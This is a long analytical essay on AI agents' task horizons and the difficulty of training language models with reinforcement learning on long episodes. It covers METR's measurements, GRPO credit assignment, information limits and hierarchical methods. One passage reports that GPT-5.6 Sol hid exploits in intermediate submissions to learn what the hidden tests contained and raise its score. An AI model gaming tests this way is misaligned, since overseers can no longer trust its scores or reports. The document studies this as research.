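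The measured ratios are smaller than 0.32. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong, gives both horizons for two models on METR's original tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

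In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Success therefore drops faster on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and then more slowly on long ones. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggest. If a model had a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, its overall 50% horizon would be 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes. The ratio would be 0.21, almost exactly the same as o3's. So the failure rate could be constant within each kind of task even though a constant rate doesn't fit the mixture. With so few pairs of figures, it is hard to tell whether this is the explanation or whether agents really become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

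Given this ratio, the extrapolated date for reliable work is later than the date for 50% success. At a ratio of 0.2, a model with a 50% horizon of one working year would have an 80% horizon of ten working weeks.

### A year of work and a year's delay

Task horizons are measured in hours of human labour, so a model could reach a horizon of 2,000 hours on schedule without having to wait a year for anything. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, they can often write a piece of code in one go, and they have less to look up. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish 2,000 hours of work in 400 hours, or less than 17 days of working nonstop.

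Even if developers trained an agent on 400-hour episodes, the horizon gap for the billing program's maintainability would still be about 66. METR's scoring program checks only the finished work, against criteria written in advance, so two agents could get the same score even if one had written a program that the next programmer would have to throw away.

METR's own results show some of what the scores omit. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of limited resources. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% standard and adds that the tasks last a day or two at most, while a software engineer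 may oversee projects lasting months or years. The November update weakens his objection about length, but it doesn't cover the later effects that people running real projects have to deal with.

METR also bases its human times on people it hires who have little or no background in each task, like new employees. Someone who already knew the project would need less time, and Naam reports an estimate that they could be up to ten times faster. At that rate, a "year of work" on METR's scale might take an insider only five or six weeks.

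Figures from inside AI companies give some idea of how much shorter horizons are in ordinary work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. The METR-style horizons he inferred from another capability index were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact multiples depend on how he converted the index into horizons, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

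The same kind of data also show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate. Both findings can be true if agents are learning to do more kinds of task some of the time but remain unreliable at many of them. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

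### Whether longer tasks mean less myopia

A longer task horizon can still reflect a real change in how far ahead a model works. METR looks for long tasks whose parts depend on one another, so it does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task might involve debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that did whatever looked best at each moment would struggle with this, because the task requires keeping notes, writing tests that will be useful only hours later, and sometimes undoing work that seemed finished.

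METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that earlier agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Agents have become better at this, and in that respect less myopic, at least about consequences within a task. Training on longer episodes may be part of the reason, although models can also carry skills over from shorter ones.

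Because errors compound over a long task, a model that makes fewer of them will complete longer tasks even if it plans no further ahead than before. Sinha and colleagues measured this improvement in models that were given the plan. METR's agents get a goal and have to work out the steps themselves, so better execution can't be the whole explanation for their longer horizons. But the task horizon is a single number that doesn't separate better planning from fewer errors.

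A model can also plan far ahead within a task while ignoring everything after it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. It gathered information early because it would be useful later. Long tasks require this kind of foresight, and the model used it to raise its score. A longer horizon would make such planning more effective without giving the model any reason to care whether the program worked the following year.

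METR's November results bear more directly on delayed outcomes because they include work whose value is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links such weaknesses to the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

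These tasks mostly test how well models handle vague standards, though, which is a separate difficulty from slow feedback. METR's researchers could judge a proposed evaluation as soon as they read it, and a developer could collect such judgments today and train on them. But the quality of a research direction may take years to become clear, even to the people who chose it.

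## Why is it hard to learn from long episodes?

An agent that works for four hours may make hundreds of decisions and get one score at the end. The score doesn't show which decisions contributed to it. Working that out is called credit assignment, and it tends to get harder as episodes lengthen, because each decision accounts for a smaller share of the result.

### From one score to every token

GRPO and its relatives deal with this bluntly. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group, the set of attempts at the same task. The common version also divides by the group's standard deviation:

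Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then assigns an attempt's advantage to every token in it, making those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the repository training by Wang and colleagues, these include tokens from sub-agents.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives +1.73 and −0.58. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents from final results alone, derives the general rule that with k successes among n attempts, each success gets √((n − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(n − k)).

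One of the two successful agents may have wasted an hour on a bad idea before recovering, and the tokens behind the bad idea get the same +1.73 as the tokens behind the recovery. One of the failed agents may have done everything right until its last command, but the tokens behind its good work still get −0.58. The method works only because good decisions are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the errors in credit cancel out over many attempts.

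It can take many attempts to tell which habits help an agent succeed. Suppose that running the tests early raises an agent's chance of success from 25% to 30%, and that the agent does this half the time. It would take about 1,300 attempts for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the habit raised the chance of success by half as much, it would take about 5,000. Training updates the agent before that much evidence has accumulated, so each update also strengthens some habits that merely coincided with success.

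A group provides no signal at all when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because all the advantages are then zero. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both outcomes is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. When rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, a single success among eight gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so one lucky attempt can dominate what the model learns from that task.

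Longer tasks make this worse because agents succeed at them less often. Under the half-life model from the previous section, an agent completes a task five times as long as its 50% horizon 3% of the time, and a task ten times as long 0.1% of the time. For an 80% chance of at least one success, a developer would need 51 attempts at the first task and about 1,650 at the second. Measured success rates fall more slowly than this on long tasks, so developers would probably need fewer attempts, but they still have good reason to avoid tasks far beyond what the agent can already do.

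### How much a score can convey

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pre-training. In pre-training, the earlier stage, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. There are about 100,000 possible tokens, so learning which one came next provides at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Most text is fairly predictable, so Ord put the usual amount at about three bits per token once pre-training is well under way.

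A pass/fail score conveys at most one bit of information, and it arrives only after the whole attempt. Reasoning models were already writing more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so training yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents, Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half, which would yield less than one bit per million tokens. He concluded that training on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

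The average information in a pass/fail score is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An outcome with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so a rare outcome conveys more than a common one. At a success rate of 1%, a success conveys 6.6 bits and a failure conveys just over 0.01 bits. Because successes are so rare, the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt. The average rises to 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. If p is the success rate, the slope of the average is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive below 50% and negative above it.

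In the example with eight attempts, the scores together convey at most 6.5 bits if the success rate is 25%. The curve is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets as little information from each score as one that fails 99% of the time. Ord pointed out that this could make it expensive to train agents to the reliability that many practical uses need.

He cautioned that the argument gives only a maximum, and that a method with a higher maximum doesn't necessarily learn more. Scores for partial success can convey more than one bit, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of pre-training goes into predicting details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

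Another gap in the argument is that a one-bit score can reinforce behavior that contains much more information. For example, an agent might look up a function's name in the documentation, use it and succeed. Training can then make the model more likely to write that name. The name takes many bits to specify, but those bits came from the environment, and the score only marked the attempt as successful.

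Ord thought reinforcement learning succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth. Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually got in the way of learning another. He expected that as reinforcement learning took up more of training, models would show fewer abilities that developers hadn't trained for. If he is right, skill at four-hour programming tasks might not carry over to other long tasks.

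### Fewer bits from harder tasks

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, extended the argument in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He split the efficiency of learning into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long episodes reduce the first factor, because each sample takes more computation. Patel argued that the second factor, the information per sample, is also tiny for most of training. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" and gives the right word one time in 100,000. Seeing the right word provides −log₂ p, or 16.6 bits. Learning only whether its guess was right provides 0.00018 bits on average, according to the entropy formula, which is about 92,000 times less.

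Patel argued that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. If so, going from 0.001% to 0.01% takes as much as going from 1% to 10%, and a model that starts from nothing spends most of its training at success rates so low that pass/fail scores provide almost no information. This is easy to miss on an ordinary chart of success rates from 0 to 100%, where pass/fail training is the better of the two methods over half the range.

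This explains why developers use reinforcement learning on models that pre-training has already made fairly capable. It also explains some of the usual remedies. A curriculum, which makes tasks harder as the model improves, keeps the success rate away from zero. Self-play in games does the same, because an opponent of equal strength gives a success rate near 50%. A value function, which is a learned estimate of the final reward partway through an attempt, could let developers train without running every attempt to the end. However, Patel noted that developers had struggled to find good intermediate signals for language models.

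He also gave the opposing case, that pre-training text may contain instructions for a task but doesn't show a model how to correct its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can teach this, so the few bits it provides may be very useful.

Patel's last example is closer to the problem of outcomes that take years. An entrepreneur who has founded several companies has learned a great deal, mostly from what she saw along the way and very little from the single bit of whether the last company succeeded. Patel didn't think anyone knew how to get a language model to learn this way, and GRPO with a single final score doesn't do it.

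### Epoch AI's reply

Ord made a second claim, which is easier to check against data, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. OpenAI had published charts of its first reasoning model, o1, on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computation for each answer raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord thought this fitted his information argument. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5, and then an end to cheap gains, because reinforcement learning would no longer be a small part of the training bill.

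Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on slopes from a handful of points and the original chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis. Ord's paper reproduces a later version that shows the relative scale, which weakens the second complaint. Epoch AI's better objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If that held for frontier models, doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100.

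Epoch AI also found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and five million that December. So a type of training that is too expensive one year may be affordable the next.

A pass/fail score still carries at most one bit, and Epoch AI didn't claim otherwise. Its reply shows that developers can get more out of the same number of scores, though nobody knows how close they are to the maximum. The growth in task horizons through 2026 gives no sign that developers had hit Ord's wall, but models also improved for other reasons.

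### Does length itself require more attempts?

Theorists have studied, in a simplified setting, how many more episodes an agent needs when it must make H decisions in a row instead of one. The one-decision problem, in which the agent gets a reward immediately, is called a contextual bandit.

For a while, the expected answer was about H times as many. Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured this in 2018 for problems where the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1, such as those with a single pass/fail score at the end. This limit keeps the comparison fair, because longer episodes would otherwise have more reward at stake.

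Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, proved that an efficient algorithm can do far better. (An earlier algorithm had already disproved the conjecture, but its running time grew exponentially.) With S states and A actions, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best possible average reward is at most proportional to:

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

multiplied by powers of the logarithm of H and the other quantities. The first term is what the one-decision problem needs anyway. If H rises from 100 to 10,000, log H only doubles, while the old conjecture would have made the number of episodes a hundred times as large.

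The algorithm records how often each action leads from one state to another, and it favours actions it has tried too rarely to rule out. Every step adds to this record, so longer episodes also provide more data. Because the total reward can't exceed 1, the sum over an episode of the uncertainty that matters stays almost constant, however many steps there are.

The assumptions exclude most of what language-model agents do. The algorithm needs a finite table of states that it can revisit many times. A language-model agent's state includes all the text it has read and written so far, and a 32,000-token window with 100,000 possible tokens can hold about 10^160,000 different texts. An agent will practically never see the same one twice, and because longer episodes produce longer histories, the number of states S grows with the episode length H. The guarantee still holds, but it allows so many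 episodes that it has no practical use.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that an action in a given state has the same chances of each result at every step. Without that assumption, the required number of episodes again grows in proportion to H. They also count only the number of episodes, not how long each one takes. Even if a four-hour task needed no more attempts than a four-minute task, each attempt would take 60 times as long.

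The result shows that a long wait for the reward does not by itself have to make learning slow. An agent that learns from everything it observes can avoid most of the slowdown, at least in small environments, but GRPO discards most of what the agent observes.

### A forecast from 2025

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered whether developers could train models directly on tasks with feedback that takes hours or days. At the time, training attempts at maths and coding problems used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the proposed tasks would need between one million and 100 million.

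In the optimistic case, algorithms would learn to spread credit from a final score over millions of tokens, and they would stay stable while learning from attempts by outdated versions of the model. Lambert cited maths training as a precedent. Many researchers had expected it to need a second model that graded each step of the reasoning, but scoring only the final answer worked better.

Lambert's case against long-episode training started with Deep Research, an OpenAI product that can generate millions of tokens to answer one question. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the system on browsing and programming tasks with the same methods as o1. Lambert took this to mean that the model had practised only the parts of a long job, and that prompting and a longer running time let it complete the whole job. If so, OpenAI built Deep Research without long-episode training, even though the product looked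 like evidence that such training worked.

He also observed that reinforcement learning usually depends on many tries at similar problems, often in thousands of simulators at once, and that harder real-world tasks allow fewer tries. Robotics researchers already face this problem, and their best systems don't come from end-to-end reinforcement learning. He worried that, with so little feedback, a model could learn to raise its score in ways developers would find hard to notice. Overall, he was slightly pessimistic.

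A year later, both technical obstacles look smaller than Lambert feared, at least for software. Wang and colleagues improved their flagship model by training it with group-relative advantages on attempts lasting hours, though they gave credit for partial progress, so the rewards were less sparse than the pass/fail scores that worried him. As for outdated attempts, *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software with a ready-made feature for training during generation, which pauses generation only to load new weights.

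Lambert's point about parallel attempts still holds. Wang and colleagues could run more than a thousand at once because a code repository is easy to copy, but nobody can copy a laboratory experiment that way.

### Outcome rewards without extra help

*Explore More, Drift Less* disputes the common belief that small models soon stop improving when rewarded only for the final result. Researchers who hold this belief have added rewards for individual steps, examples from stronger models or libraries of ready-made skills. The paper attributes the problem to two flaws in the training: groups of attempts were too small to contain both successes and failures on hard tasks, and repeated updates on a small set of tasks made the model's behaviour too narrow.

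Its main experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday applications that an agent operates by writing code. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on only 90 tasks. It made 32 attempts at each task before every update and earned a reward only if it passed all the tests for that task. A small penalty discouraged it from moving too far from its original behaviour. After 90 updates, its average success rate on new tasks had risen from 22.8% to 79.5%. With twice as many turns and a longer context at test time, it reached 86.9% in a single run and led the public leaderboard in February 2026.

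With four tries at each task and the larger limits, the same untrained model solved 58.9% of tasks at least once. So training did more than make the model repeat successes it could easily have reached by chance, although four tries is a weak test of that.

The paper then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time:

| Change | Effect on success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of attempts, each on half of it | −17.4 |
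| Groups of 8 attempts instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Each attempt weighted equally, whatever its length | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | −1.8 |

The last row matters for Ord's argument because partial credit was the obvious way to get more than one bit from each attempt, and it didn't help here. The paper tested each change only once and treats the 1.8-point drop as suggestive, but a large benefit from partial credit seems unlikely in this setting.

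The result for smaller groups is harder to interpret because they cut the total number of attempts to a quarter, so some of the 16.4-point difference may reflect less practice. The paper lists a comparison with equal computation as its most important missing check.

The first row appears to be evidence against learning from outdated attempts, since the second update in each pair used attempts from before the first. But splitting the batch also doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier, and the paper doesn't identify which change caused the harm. Wang and colleagues' model improved with attempts that were 1.5 updates old on average, so slightly outdated attempts don't always prevent learning.

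In the main run, the model made 259,200 attempts and wrote an average of about 11,000 tokens in each, or 2.8 billion in total. Each attempt received one pass/fail score at the end, so the scores contain at most 259,200 bits, or 32 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Ord was right that such scores carry very little information, but training on them more than tripled the model's success rate. Pre-training had presumably supplied most of the knowledge, so this training only had to select among things the model could already do occasionally.

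The method also worked on software repair, where a 9-billion-parameter model went from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug reports. In both settings, a program checks the result and attempts last tens of turns. The paper doesn't claim that its conclusions extend to open-ended research or other tasks that a program can't check.

Reliable infrastructure mattered about as much as the algorithm. Before the developers fixed faults in the simulated applications, training runs stalled at a success rate of around 47%. Similar runs afterwards reached 73 to 74%. Under a pass/fail reward, a crash the agent didn't cause counts as a failure, and longer attempts leave more time for crashes.

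### A cost for hours, a limit for longer waits

For episodes that last hours, these difficulties can mostly be overcome with more compute. More attempts make up for noisy credit assignment, larger groups find rare successes, and easier tasks can bring a model to the point where harder ones give some signal. This can take a lot of compute. The AppWorld run took about 2,690 GPU-hours (42 hours on 64 GPUs), and its attempts were much shorter than Alibaba's. But attempts can run in parallel, so extra machines can keep the wait down.

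Updates have to run one after another, because each starts from the model the last one produced. The AppWorld run finished a round of attempts and an update every 28 minutes. The same 90 updates would take at least 15 days if every attempt took four hours, and at least 90 weeks if every attempt took a week.

A developer could avoid the wait by updating the model while attempts are still running, but the attempts would become stale. At the pace of Alibaba's flagship run, one update every 94 minutes, a week-long attempt would be about 107 updates out of date by the time the model learned from it. That is more updates than either training run made in total, so the model would finish training before it had learned from a single attempt. Methods that tolerate older attempts would help, but published results with attempts one or two updates out of date give little reason to expect those methods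 to work at a hundred.

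## Can hierarchy or training on short tasks replace long episodes?

Learning from a week-long attempt is slow because the attempt takes a week and because one score has to cover thousands of decisions. Developers can use horizon reduction, in which the agent chooses among larger pieces of behaviour, so fewer decisions lie between an action and its reward even though the task is the same. They can also train on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones, which is called horizon generalization. Both have worked in experiments, within limits, but neither makes real-world results arrive sooner.

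### Choosing once for many steps

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level of the agent decides what to do next, and a lower level works out the individual actions. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1999, with the options framework. An option is a behaviour, such as walking to a door, with three parts. Its start condition lists the states in which the agent may begin it, its inner policy picks the actions while it runs, and its stopping rule gives the probability that it ends in each state the agent reaches. A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer behaviours.

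Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of an action, meaning the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. They build the estimate from the next reward and their own estimate for the state that follows. With options, the equation jumps over all k steps that the option lasts:

Q(s, o) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

Q(s, o) is the value of starting option o in state s, and E means the average over possible outcomes. The option ends in state s′, and the maximum is over the options o′ the agent could start there.

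Suppose a task takes 1,000 actions and the only reward comes at the end. If each option lasts 50 actions, the agent makes 20 decisions. Without options, the estimate for each action depends on the estimate for the next, through 1,000 links. If every link adds an error of 0.1% of the reward in the same direction, the first estimate is off by the whole reward, compared with 2% for 20 links. Options also make exploration easier because there are fewer sequences to try. Two possible actions at each step give about 10³⁰¹ sequences, while ten options at each of 20 decisions give 10²⁰.

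Options help because the agent can practise a 50-step piece separately and reuse it elsewhere, but they don't make the agent more patient or reduce the reliability it needs. Twenty 50-step options discount the final reward exactly as much as 1,000 single steps do. To finish the task 82% of the time, the agent has to complete each option 99% of the time, so each action has to be about 99.98% reliable, the same as without options.

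### A billion steps of robot data

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data could make up for a long horizon. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. Their four simulated tasks included moving eight cubes into place with a robot arm and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. For each task, they recorded up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times as many as usual. They gave the algorithms the positions of objects directly, so that poor vision couldn't explain a failure.

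None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times as large helped on some tasks but did not solve the cube task.

To find out why, Park and colleagues built an artificial combination lock. The agent moves through a row of states, each with two buttons. The correct button moves it forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One version of the algorithm updated its estimates one step at a time and the other 64 steps at a time, so a lock with 4,096 states required a chain of 4,096 estimates in the first version and 64 in the second. The one-step version did worse as the lock got longer, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Neighboring estimates in the chain agreed about equally well in both versions, but the one-step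 version's estimates had drifted much further from the true values. Larger networks and slower learning gave little or no improvement.

Park and colleagues then shortened the horizon in two ways on the robot tasks. The first uses longer jumps to shorten the chain of value estimates. The second uses a two-level policy, in which the higher level picks a subgoal and the lower level works toward it, to make each action easier to choose. The two changes helped on different tasks. With the eight cubes, for instance, imitating the recordings made no progress until the policy had two levels. Their method, SHARSA, uses both changes. It proposes several subgoals like those in the recordings, picks the one with the highest estimated value and imitates the recorded movements to reach it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks.

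This is strong evidence that the number of decisions can itself be an obstacle, since the extra data had not removed it. But no method mastered all four tasks, and Park and colleagues say that two levels reduce the build-up of error without eliminating it. The length of each piece also matters. In *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot crossed a giant maze 4% of the time with pieces of five steps, 73% with 25 and 26% with 75. A simpler body in a maze of the same class did best with 75. For such tasks, someone has to find a suitable length or build a system that can find one.

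The results carry over only partly to language models. GRPO doesn't build a chain of value estimates, so this kind of drift can't occur. Its problem with long attempts is that it spreads a single score over every token, as described in the previous section.

### Making length the only difference

Longer tasks are usually harder at each step, so it is difficult to tell whether length or per-step difficulty causes trouble in training. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, separated the two by building tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions an agent needed. Length alone made training severely unstable. Agents rarely found a complete solution by chance, and it was hard to tell which of their actions had mattered.

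Reducing the horizon made training stable again and improved results on long tasks. The plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways of doing this, which worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One was to let the agent use macro actions, which bundle several steps into a single choice. In Sudoku, that could mean filling in several cells at once. The other was to break the goal into subgoals.

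Agents may also learn to waste steps on longer tasks. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compared two training methods on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 15 actions. With a version of GRPO, the agent took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while the other method kept it close to the shortest solution. So the problems caused by a long horizon depend partly on the training algorithm, as they did for Park and colleagues.

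### Planners, sub-agents and summaries

A language model can write its own subgoals, so nobody has to program a list of options in advance. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as planner and executor. The model first writes a plan as a series of subgoals in ordinary language, then works through them in order, writing a special marker to signal that each one is finished. In terms of the options framework, the subgoal is the instruction to the inner policy, and the marker is the stopping rule. If the marker doesn't appear within a step limit, the attempt ends with a penalty.

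Training alternates between the two roles. In the planning phase, the model writes a group of plans for the same task and carries each one out. Each plan gets the score of the resulting attempt, and the update changes only the probabilities of the words in the plans. In the execution phase, the model makes a new group of attempts, all using the best plan. Because the plan is the same, differences in score come from the execution, and the update applies only to the actions. This assigns credit more precisely than GRPO does, but it still doesn't distinguish between individual actions.

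On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, HiMAC succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier reinforcement learning method that Jin and colleagues tested. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of HiMAC reached 89.9%, a lead of 3.8 points. Jin and colleagues also report that HiMAC needed far fewer training iterations, but each iteration includes two groups of attempts, so the saving in attempts may be smaller.

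The gain probably isn't specific to planning. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores from a curriculum built around the states from which an agent can already finish reliably. From a state just outside this set, the agent has to learn only the few actions that lead into it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 90.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop. The tasks are also short by current standards. HiMAC's attempts on WebShop stop after 15 steps, while Alibaba's repository-writing agents make hundreds of requests in one attempt.

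Those agents use a looser form of hierarchy when they hand work to sub-agents. For the main agent, a sub-agent's whole run is a single decision, much like an option. But the sub-agents' tokens got the same credit as all the others, so the learning was not hierarchical.

Replacing an agent's history with a summary gives it less to read before its next decision but doesn't reduce the number of decisions it makes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes systems that fit a task into one context window, systems that use surrounding software to continue beyond it, and systems that keep information across separate tasks. The title refers to models' difficulties with long tasks, not to the ratio of delay to training horizon used here. Developers can also train a model to summarise. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and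 colleagues, 2026) mentions CompactionRL, which trains a model both to do a task and to write the summaries it will need along the way.

### When short practice is enough

Hierarchy still leaves developers training on long tasks. It would be much cheaper to train on short ones only, and there is a mathematical case in which that is enough. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that try to reach a goal state from some starting state. They call a policy planning-invariant if it takes the same action toward a distant goal as toward a sensible waypoint on the way there. They measured distance with a function d that obeys the triangle inequality:

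d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Here s is the start, g the goal and w any waypoint, so a detour through w is never shorter than the direct route. They proved that if a policy built on such a distance is optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart, it is optimal for those any distance apart.

The proof repeatedly doubles the distance the agent can handle. Suppose the agent can already reach any goal within c steps. A goal up to 2c steps away has a waypoint within c steps, and the right action for reaching the waypoint is also right for reaching the goal. The agent can therefore handle goals up to 2c steps away, then 4c, and so on. Six doublings take it from 16 steps to 1,024.

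The proof requires the agent to be optimal over every short distance, including in parts of the world that it would enter only late in a long task. Myers and colleagues say explicitly that they don't cover states the agent has never seen. In the billing program example, the agent would need equally good practice on the first two hours of the project and on two-hour stretches in the third year, when the code has grown and the tax rules have changed. The proof also assumes that each short stretch is optimal, so a trained model's small mistakes could still add up.

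### Chains of school maths problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long tasks by linking word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's earnings in one problem might determine the price of a wallet in the next. The model got a reward only if the final answer was right. Training started with single problems and added one problem at a time, up to chains of five.

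The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model before training, after training on single problems only, and after the full curriculum. Both kinds of training used the same amount of computation.

| Problems in chain | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
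| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Training on single problems improved the model on single problems but hardly changed anything else. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 82.8% on one problem would give 68.5% on a chain of two, but the model scored 35.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* had argued that small gains on single steps compound into much longer tasks. Motwani and colleagues think that long chains also require skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Part of the shortfall might arise because a number carried over from one problem can make the next one more awkward than its original version.

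The curriculum helped on chains longer than any in training, but the model still scored only 2.2% at length eight. It also helped a little on harder mathematics, raising the AIME 2024 score from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of one or two of the competition's 30 problems.

The order of training mattered a lot. Training only on chains of five left accuracy at that length at 1.5%, below where it started, and mixing all lengths at random did even worse. The group calculation from the previous section may explain this. At a success rate of 3.6%, a group of eight attempts has about a one in four chance of containing any success. After training on chains of up to four, the success rate at length five was already 9.2%, which raises that chance to more than one in two. Motwani and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of the training, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length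 if training starts at full length, but only polynomially with a curriculum.

h1 is therefore better evidence for gradually lengthening episodes than for avoiding long ones. *R-Horizon* (2025) also links existing problems into dependent chains, and describes this as a cheap way to get long training tasks. It is cheap because somebody already knows the answer to every link. A developer can't chain together a hundred known answers to get a known answer about code three years from now.

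### Four steps, then eight, then sixteen

Nie and colleagues got a much worse result from training on short tasks. They taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model to process tables with simple tools, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step, the model saw the tables made so far and chose the next instruction from two options. After training on examples of four-step tasks, it completed all 20 four-step test tasks, five of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks.

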